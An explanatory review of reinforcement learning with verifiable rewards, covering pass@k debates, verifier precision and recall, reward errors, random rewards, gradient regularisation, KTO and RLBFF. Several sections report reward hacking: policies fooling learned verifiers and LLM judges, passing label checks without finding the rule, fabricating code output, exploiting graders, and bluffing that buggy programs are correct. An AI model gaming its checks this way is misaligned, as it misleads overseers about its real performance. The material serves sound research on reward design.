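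For code, Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained with RLVR on 12,000 programming problems. As in mathematics, it solved more problems on the first attempt than the model it started from. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to find bugs, and rewarded a bug report only if it included an input on which the program failed. In one run, the share of reports that passed this check rose from 73% to 80% on unseen programs.

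Training on one subject may do little to improve a model's performance in another. After Oh and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with RLVR, its accuracy on easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose only from 25.4% to 26.4%, and its accuracy on medium problems stayed at 2.1%.

Lambert also counts precise instruction following as a verifiable task, because a short program can check whether a response meets a word limit or follows a required format. None of these three studies measured instruction following, so their gains in mathematics and code do not show how much RLVR improves it.

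### Whether RLVR adds ability

According to Lambert, models are robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code, so most developers use no reward model there. First-attempt accuracy usually doesn't fall, but there is dispute about the range of problems a model can solve when allowed many attempts.

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, then for one problem

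$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@*k* at a large *k* roughly measures what a model can solve at all. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, that falls to about 2.5%.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new reasoning, and that it often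 narrows the range of solvable problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every *k*.

They also tested whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions itself. It gave them high probability, but the test used only two problems. In another experiment, adding a small KL penalty to keep the model close to the reference model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

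Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, and that is its true success rate, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions, which can hurt performance on other problems. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems) raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

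They then trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from groups with no successes, so the gain presumably depends on their reward of −1 for a wrong answer, which makes the sampled failures less likely. One step in their argument is too strong, because one success in eight rollouts does not mean that the true success rate is one in eight. A problem with a true rate of 0.1% will sometimes produce a success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only about 23%, so reinforcing that success would extend what the model can solve.

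Ordinary RLVR also made some previously unsolved problems solvable in their experiments, although more problems went from solved to unsolved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly found that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem has only about a 54% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, so the problem can seem lost or gained even when the success rate has not changed.

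*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested which crossings exceed such noise. A crossing counted only if the trained model was reliably ahead at some *k* and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard at the usual limits on response length, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of models tested.

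The length limit affected the result because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 30.6% of its responses, while its trained version, DeepScaleR, ran out in 12.2%. The crossing appeared only at longer limits and was statistically reliable only at 32,000 tokens. At that limit, on 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed reliable crossings and two with 7 billion did not. One of the smaller models, ProRL, came from a group that had attributed earlier crossings to too little training.

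Yang also found that RLVR can have opposite effects on problems that start out equally hard. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training made hard problems easier. The whole loss at large *k* came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, where the trained model settled on the same wrong answer.

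Studies of models' internal activity have not settled whether training lets models solve new problems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found no improvement in how well its activations distinguished sound steps from planted mistakes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged only during training. Neither finding shows which problems a model can newly solve. Bangera and Gupta's model also improved from 94.5% to 96.9% on GSM8K when allowed 256 attempts per problem. They take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge, but by Yue and colleagues' measure, the gain counts as an expansion of what the model can solve.

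Together, the experiments show that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. They do not support the claims that it adds nothing or that it always narrows the range of problems a model can solve. For a user who sees one answer, a rise from 1% to 50% in the chance of a correct answer is a large gain, even if the base model would eventually have found the solution. Losses in the range of problems a model can solve matter more to a developer who samples hundreds of responses and uses a verifier to pick out a correct one.

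### Admitting ignorance

Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of success. In a GRPO group with one correct guess, five wrong answers and two "I don't know" responses, the "I don't know" responses get the same negative advantage as the wrong answers, and the update reinforces the correct guess.

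A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ and "I don't know" still earns 0, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. Ideally, the policy would learn to answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain otherwise.

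Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. By their formula, the model should switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of 2.34. At a quarter of this threshold, it abstained on 1% to 3% of unseen problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose during training until answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. At that setting it abstained on 11% of the problems it had often got wrong and 1% of the rest, but the penalty mostly changed how often the model answered overall and did not teach it to recognise what it didn't know.

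Their main experiments concern a different kind of unsupported answer. A coding model had to call a program correct or buggy. "Correct" earned 0.3 without any check, and "buggy" earned an amount *r* only with an input that exposed the bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is then a bluff that always pays. If the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability *p*, honesty earns more on average if *pr* > 0.3. The results of single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model broadly follow this rule:

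| Expected reward for honesty ÷ reward for bluffing | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell and then recovered because "correct" is also the right answer for half the programs. Training on those programs makes the model more likely to answer "correct" for every program, including buggy ones. Once the model reliably recognises correct programs, this effect fades and honesty can recover. At a ratio of 3, training has the opposite effect, and the model calls many correct programs buggy.

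The check also helps because the model can get better at passing it. In Datalog experiments with a ratio of 0.95, where bluffing initially earned slightly more reward, all four runs with a real checker ended at 68% to 85% honesty. Four control runs gave honest answers the same average reward, but at random, regardless of whether their justification was valid. All four ended at 1% honesty or less. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving at honest answers and abandoning them. They suggest rewarding honest answers generously at first, then lowering the reward once the model succeeds more often.

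The models were small, and the researchers deliberately left "correct" unchecked even though tests could have caught the bugs. Each buggy program therefore represents one that a real test suite would miss. The results show how such a gap can train a model to bluff, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary RLVR.

### Persona and style

A correctness reward can change a model's style even though no style earns a reward directly. Oh and colleagues explain this with the solution to the penalised objective. If the reference model uses style *s* with probability π_ref(*s*) and solves the problem correctly in that style with probability μ(*s*), the trained policy uses it in proportion to

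$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\left[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\right]$$

Suppose a model writes half its solutions in textbook style, of which 80% are correct, and half in the voice of a small child, of which 40% are correct. RLVR with β = 0.5 raises the textbook style to about 63% of responses. Training this way makes styles that go with wrong answers less common, even if a user wants one of them for a story or a role-play.

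The measured effect was small. On PersonaGym, a test of role-playing, the score for staying in character fell from 3.19 before RLVR to 3.06 after it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems lowered the score more, to 2.53, so the loss is not unique to verifiable rewards. Oh and colleagues also found that an RLVR-trained Qwen model played a kindergartener less convincingly than a smaller Llama model, but the two models differ in many ways besides RLVR.

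Their remedy, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona to each training problem and leaves the reward unchanged. Correct solutions written in character also earned rewards, so the model could improve at mathematics without abandoning the personas. The role-playing score rose to 3.41, and accuracy on MATH500 was 47.1%, about the same as with ordinary RLVR. In this case, changing the prompts was enough to protect role-playing ability, which the verifier did not check.

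### Safety behaviour

A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so training on it neither rewards nor penalizes the policy for refusing them. The policy's refusals can still change, because training on one kind of prompt affects responses to others. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained their coding model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to 0% within 30 steps.

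They also cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the models' tendency to refuse. This experiment is closer to safety, but a model that tries to solve an impossible problem will not necessarily help with a dangerous request.

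These results show that RLVR can change a model's refusals, but not whether it makes the model more or less safe. Training that always rewards an answer might make a model less likely to refuse in general, while better reasoning might help it recognise a harmful request. To find out, developers would have to test the model on the same requests before and after RLVR. They would need to include both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones.

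## Which errors each reward makes

A reward can go to a bad response or miss a good one. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) express the common view that human feedback has poor precision and good recall, while verifiable rewards have good precision and poor recall. They argue that reward models give high scores for features such as length or agreement with the user, while verifiers miss correct answers in an unexpected form. They support this view with examples from earlier work rather than by measuring both rewards on the same responses.

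### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of rewarded responses that are good, and recall is the share of good responses that are rewarded. Suppose the question is how long a journey takes, the reference answer is "3 hours", and the policy produces eight responses. The verifier checks each response for that exact string. The reward model scores each response, and any score above a chosen threshold counts as a reward.

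| Response | Correct? | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 hours", clear working | Yes | Reward | Reward |
| "3 hours", untidy working | Yes | Reward | None |
| "180 minutes", clear working | Yes | None | Reward |
| "Three hours", clear working | Yes | None | Reward |
| "2 hours", long and polished | No | None | Reward |
| "3.5 hours", long and polished | No | None | Reward |
| "5 hours", one line | No | None | None |
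| "30 hours", one line | No | None | None |

The verifier rewards two of the four correct responses and no wrong ones, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The reward model rewards five responses, three of them correct, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. The other two are among the four wrong responses, which makes its false positive rate 50%.

### A comparison on 750 responses

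Tao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made this comparison on 250 mathematics problems that are hard to verify. Half had complicated answer formats that often lead checkers to reject correct answers. The other half were problems that experts considered difficult and that a small Llama model solved less than 5% of the time. Three language models each answered every problem, giving 750 responses.

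| Reward | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: math_reward | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based: math_verify | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Mathematics reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

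The percentages imply that 386 of the responses were correct. The strictest checker accepted 40 responses, 39 of them correct, and rejected the other 347 correct ones.

These results support the claim that rule-based checkers are precise. They support the claim about recall less, since recall differed almost sevenfold between programs written for the same job. The reward model had the highest recall only at a low threshold. At a threshold of 7, its recall and precision were both lower than the best checker's.

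The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, also differs from the ones used in RLHF. Developers train most mathematics reward models on problems with checkable answers, as Tao and colleagues point out, so the comparison does not directly test a model of human preferences. Whether the model mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones also depends on the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on another set of problems, with artificially corrupted wrong answers, the same model accepted 2% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

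Precision also falls as prompts get harder, because there are more wrong responses to accept by mistake. About half of the 750 responses were correct, but a policy starting training on hard problems gets a much smaller share right. If only 10% had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, the reward model's precision at the lowest threshold would have been about 18% instead of 67.7%, and the strictest checker's precision would have fallen to about 80%.

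Thresholds matter less if the optimiser uses the reward model's scores directly. GRPO then needs correct responses to score higher than wrong responses to the same prompt, and these figures do not measure whether they do.

### Why checkers reject correct answers

A program matches "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or the angle 0.5π with 90°, only if someone has written a rule for it. Tao and colleagues found that one checker failed when an answer listed its items in a different order from the reference. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. Developers can therefore fix part of the recall problem without changing the kind of reward.

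Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the problem on four datasets commonly used for training. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses as correct or incorrect, and human annotators closely agreed with its labels on a sample. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based checkers each had precision above 99%. Their recall averaged 86%, falling to 78% on a harder dataset and below 60% on general science questions. Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, because they solved problems with more complicated answers. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

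When the checker rejects a correct solution, training can make that solution less likely. For example, if two of four rollouts are correct and the checker rejects one of them, GRPO gives the rejected solution the same negative advantage as the wrong ones. The policy can avoid this by learning the format that the checker accepts, which is easy when the answer is a single number and harder when it has no standard form.

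To recover these lost rewards, Huang and colleagues added a small language model that rechecked only the responses the rule-based checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with both checks averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared to 55.0% when trained with rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the choice between rules and a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the training answers were hard to verify.

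Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the second check by fine-tuning a language model for verification. On the responses that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, but training with it produced worse results. After about 450 iterations, the reward climbed steeply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, and accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had found ways to earn the reward with responses that contained no real answer. Even the best version from that run averaged only 55.6%.

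This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Precision and recall on a fixed set of responses did not predict it, because the policy went on to write responses unlike those in the set. A test with deliberately bad answers predicted it better. The fine-tuned verifier accepted up to 35% of the bad answers of any one type, while a verifier that judged without first writing out its reasoning accepted about 1% at most. When the researchers trained a policy with the second verifier, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

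The language model in the first, successful experiment also accepted many of the bad answers in this test, but the policy never exploited that flaw during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find it. A training run without reward hacking therefore does not prove that the verifier is sound.

### Exact checks of the wrong thing

The rule-based checkers in these studies had high precision, so the final answers they accepted were almost always right. But developers sometimes want more than a right answer or a passed test.

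The gap can be large for code. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. But stricter tests can reject correct programs. On MBPP, another benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

A 2026 experiment in the survey shows how training can widen such a gap. The task was to find a general rule that explained a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the response produced the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to produce the labels without finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The measured reward and the true quality began to diverge at about step 250, even though the checker compared the labels correctly throughout. A different checker designed to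 give this shortcut no credit kept the gap near zero.

The survey also covers a 2026 benchmark in which 13 frontier models used tools to complete tasks that scripts then graded. The models exploited weaknesses in the grading in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Making the graders harder to exploit reduced the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks completed. The benchmark tested finished models, so it does not show whether RLVR or another part of their training caused the exploitation.

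Proof checkers have the same limitation in a milder form. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. If someone mistranslates "there are infinitely many primes" into Lean, a model could earn the full reward by proving something easier.

Incomplete tests do not always harm training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete MBPP tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on unseen problems hardly changed. The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps.

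### Random and systematic errors

These cases differ in whether the policy can learn to cause the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, among responses of the same true quality, it is independent of the prompt and the response. A systematic error depends on the prompt or the response, as when a checker rejects a particular format or accepts any answer that contains a certain word.

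Random errors have a simple effect on the average reward. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ₊ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₋. Wrong responses then earn ρ₊ on average and correct ones earn 1 − ρ₋. The difference between the two is

$$J=1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so this difference, *J*, determines how strongly the reward favours correct responses. If both error rates are 20%, *J* is 0.6, and the reward still favours correct responses, but less strongly than it would without errors. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong responses.

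In Tao and colleagues' comparison, *J* was 0.68 for the best rule-based checker, between 0.44 and 0.51 for the reward model at the thresholds they tried, and 0.10 for the strictest checker. If the errors had been random, the imprecise reward model would have given a stronger signal than two of the three precise checkers.

In experiments with artificial errors, some policies still learn when many rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. At 50%, where *J* is 0, it did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although *J* was still 0.4. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The kind of error also matters. At the same *J*, a code-writing model ended with a lower score when most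 of the errors were false positives than when most were false negatives.

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to an otherwise exact checker and used it to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and later reached about the same accuracy as with an exact checker. Moderate random errors also delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

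False positives had worse effects. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, it was rewarding nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving at a lower level.

The result also depended on what a shortcut led the model to do. In one experiment, any response containing "Certainly" earned the reward. The model opened with the word and then usually did the sum properly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an exact checker. When the rewarded word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

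The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them evenly made more errors but only stopped progress early. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy depended on how often the model used the rewarded word before training and how much higher a response with that word scored than its group. When a false reward came only half the time, the model did not learn to seek it. The experiment used simple sums with planted errors, so it shows what systematic errors can do, but not how often real verifiers make them.

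### Training with cheap judges

Real judges make a mixture of random and systematic errors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's accuracy matters on medical, legal and financial questions, where no rule can check a whole response. Each prompt had a rubric of weighted criteria, and an LLM judge decided whether a response met each one. The researchers used different judges to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They then had three expensive frontier models score the trained models, and measured each training judge's accuracy against the frontier models' verdicts.

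Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the judge gave scores that were on average 1.0 point below those from the best training judge across all settings. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. A rule that chose the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7%, with an average gap of 2.7 points. Losses were larger in some settings, such as one set of medical questions where the cheapest choice was 6.2 points behind and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

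Agreement with the frontier models helped to identify very bad judges but did not rank the rest reliably. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 on the medical questions when trained with GPT oss 20B as the judge and 0.46 when trained with Grok. Training with one weak judge left the smallest policy well below its starting point. Qwen3 8B also ended below its starting point when it acted as its own judge, although its agreement was moderately good. This may be partly because agreement counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights the criteria and GRPO uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

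The study supports trying a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one, but it does not show that errors are harmless. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the training results, and they never trained a policy with the frontier models, so they cannot say how much quality is lost by using the cheaper judges instead. The frontier models may also make the same mistakes as the training judges, in which case neither the accuracy figures nor the final scores would reveal them.

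### Gains from random rewards

Some models have improved when trained with rewards that carried no information. Shao and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that rewards for format alone, and even for incorrect answers, also produced large gains in the Qwen2.5-Math family.

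Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Qwen's gains therefore do not show that RLVR works regardless of the reward.

Random rewards do not favour correct responses on average, so the improvement must come from something else in the training or the model. One explanation is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

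A second explanation involves clipping, which limits the size of updates. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping reinforces habits the model already has, such as solving problems in a code-like style. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that clipping under random rewards is too weak to act as a learning signal and mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. The paper instead relates the gains to the strength of the model, and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

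*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested whether the quality of the rollouts could explain the gains. It trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so some property of the model being trained must also matter.

These findings weaken other evidence about rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. An improvement by Qwen2.5-Math on an old benchmark is weak evidence of a reward's quality unless the researchers also report the result of training with a random reward. The experiment with reversed rewards is more convincing in this respect, because the model did not learn when half of the questions had the wrong reward.

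### Gradient regularisation

Developers who cannot remove every error from a reward can try to keep the policy away from responses on which the reward is wrong. The KL penalty does this by holding the policy near its starting point, which also limits what it can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that lets the policy move further but steers it away from narrow peaks in the reward.

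Their argument assumes that true quality changes gradually, so two very similar responses should deserve similar rewards. If a reward model gives one of them a much higher score, at least one score must be wrong. Suppose the true rewards of two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ by at most *L*δ, and let *P* be the probability that the policy samples two responses that close whose scores differ by more than a larger amount *K*. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

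$$2\left(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\right)^2P$$

With *K* = 2, *L*δ = 0.5 and *P* = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. A policy that samples fewer such pairs lowers this minimum, so the researchers look for broad, flat regions of high reward. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\gamma\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

where *g* is the gradient, which describes how the expected reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the parameters would alter the reward a lot, which is typical on the slopes of a narrow peak. The training software estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small shift in the parameters.

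The researchers compared this method with the KL penalty for three kinds of reward. With a reward model trained on preferences, the resulting policy's responses won more often in comparisons judged by GPT. With a rule-based mathematics reward for both format and correctness, the method kept the policy from focusing too much on format. With an LLM judge, it prevented reward hacking. In one run without the method, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool a judge that had access to the correct answers, and the gradient grew sharply as true accuracy collapsed.

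A single method helped with all three, which suggests that their failures have something in common, despite the usual contrast between imprecise reward models and precise verifiers. The theory is less general than the experiments because it assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between them, both of which are hard to define for text. It also does not cover regions where the reward is flat and wrong. Egashira and colleagues' checker created such a region when it accepted nearly every wrong answer. The gradient there is close to zero, so penalizing the gradient's size would not move the policy out.

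## Turning human feedback into yes/no judgments on named principles

The KL penalty and gradient regularisation limit how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward, but they do not correct the reward. A preference reward is flawed partly because its data show which response a person preferred but not why. Developers can instead ask whether a response has one named quality, such as clarity. The answer is yes or no, like a verifier's result, but the question can concern almost anything people value.

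### Three binary signals

| Label | Question | Example | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Does the response pass the check? | The final answer is 77 | Qualities the check does not cover |
| Good or bad | Is this a good response? | A thumbs-up for an explanation of opportunity cost | The reason |
| Yes or no on a principle | Does the response satisfy this principle? | "Clarity: yes" for the same explanation | Every other quality |

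RLVR uses correct/incorrect labels. Users give good/bad labels when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI added such ratings to GPT-4o's reward. These labels are easier to collect than comparisons because a person needs to see only one response.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a policy directly on good/bad labels, without pairs or a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who found that people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each labelled response, the method computes how much more likely the response has become since training began:

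$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It compares this number with a reference point *z*₀, an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\left(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\right)\right] & \text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma\left(\beta(z_0-r_\theta)\right)\right] & \text{if the response is bad}\end{cases}$$

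where the two λ weights let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one sort, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. Training therefore makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. If the policy raises the probability of good responses only by drifting away from the reference model in general, *z*₀ rises too and the loss does not fall.

With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, a good response has a loss of 0.5 when *r* equals *z*₀ and 0.27 when *r* is 10 above *z*₀. When *r* is 50 below *z*₀, the loss is 0.99, but the curve is almost flat there, so training hardly changes the response's probability. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the policy from learning correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn, a risk that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

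In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. One of the larger differences was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same data. In another test, KTO trained on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model won 63% of comparisons with a reference response, compared with 60% for DPO, although the error margins overlap.

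Most of these labels came from preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad. They call this assumption naive because a rejected response may still be good. The results show that KTO can learn without pairs, but not how it performs on thumbs ratings from real users. Hugging Face's widely used training library still supports KTO through its *KTO Trainer*, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make models more factual.

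### The argument for RLBFF

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed supplementing good/bad labels with the reasons behind them. In Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), a reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and judges whether the response satisfies the principle. Earlier systems used roughly ten fixed principles in narrow areas, such as whether a refusal included a brief apology. RLBFF draws more than a thousand principles from people's written comments on responses.

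Wang and colleagues use named principles because people like responses for different reasons. The top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while the top answer on a mathematics forum tends to be the most correct. A model trained on both sets of votes learns an unclear mixture of humour and correctness, whereas a yes/no label on a named principle records only whether the response satisfies that principle.

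Judging each named principle separately distinguishes the qualities of a response but doesn't determine which of them matters for a new prompt. A person giving an overall preference decides whether a clear explanation with a small error is better than a dense one without errors. With a "yes" for clarity and a "no" for accuracy, that decision is left to whoever chooses the principle or weighs several of them against each other. A model can also still learn to judge clarity by length, as it could with preferences, and the label "clarity" can then hide the mistake it was meant to prevent.

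RLBFF judges one response at a time for two reasons. First, people who write feedback online usually describe one thing, such as a restaurant, and rarely compare it explicitly with another. Second, comparisons suffer from position bias, meaning that the order of the responses affects the judge's choice. Wang and colleagues measured this bias in RewardAnything, a reward model that compares responses. On JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can identify the better response, RewardAnything was right in 77.1% of cases when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

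A judge who sees only one response needs an absolute standard. Two people can agree that one explanation is clearer than another and still disagree on whether either is clear enough for a "yes". Comparing two responses avoids this problem, but the judge may favor one because of the order in which they appear. Running each comparison in both orders reduces this bias but doubles the number of judgments. A developer can also compare every response with the same reference response, as *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model, describes for tasks without a verifier.

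Wang and colleagues chose yes/no answers over a five-point scale because people use scales differently. One annotator's 3 may be another's 4, and annotators find it even harder to agree on the difference between "concise" and "very concise". *Step 3.5 Flash* provides some support for this choice. Its developers found that an intermediate grade often conflicted with expert preferences, and they report clearer learning signals and faster convergence after mapping their grades to binary rewards.

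Allowing only yes or no can also discard useful information. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues object that binary labels for comparisons lose ties and judgments such as "slightly better". *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports a related result for principles, in which a judge scored responses from 0 to 100 and used more than 90 different values. With one set of criteria, 47% of the scores for preferred responses were 80 or above, compared with 28% for rejected responses. Only 5% of the scores for preferred responses were below 10, compared with 19% for rejected ones. The scores therefore carried information about quality, but a single cut-off at 80 would treat the rejected responses that reached it as equal to the best responses.

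### The four-column comparison

Wang and colleagues summarise their case by rating three kinds of feedback as good or poor on four properties:

| | Wide coverage | Interpretability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Good only for checkable tasks, so rated poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) | Good | Good | Good | Good |

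The claim about coverage is the easiest to accept, because people can write a principle about humour, safety or readable code as easily as one about correct answers.

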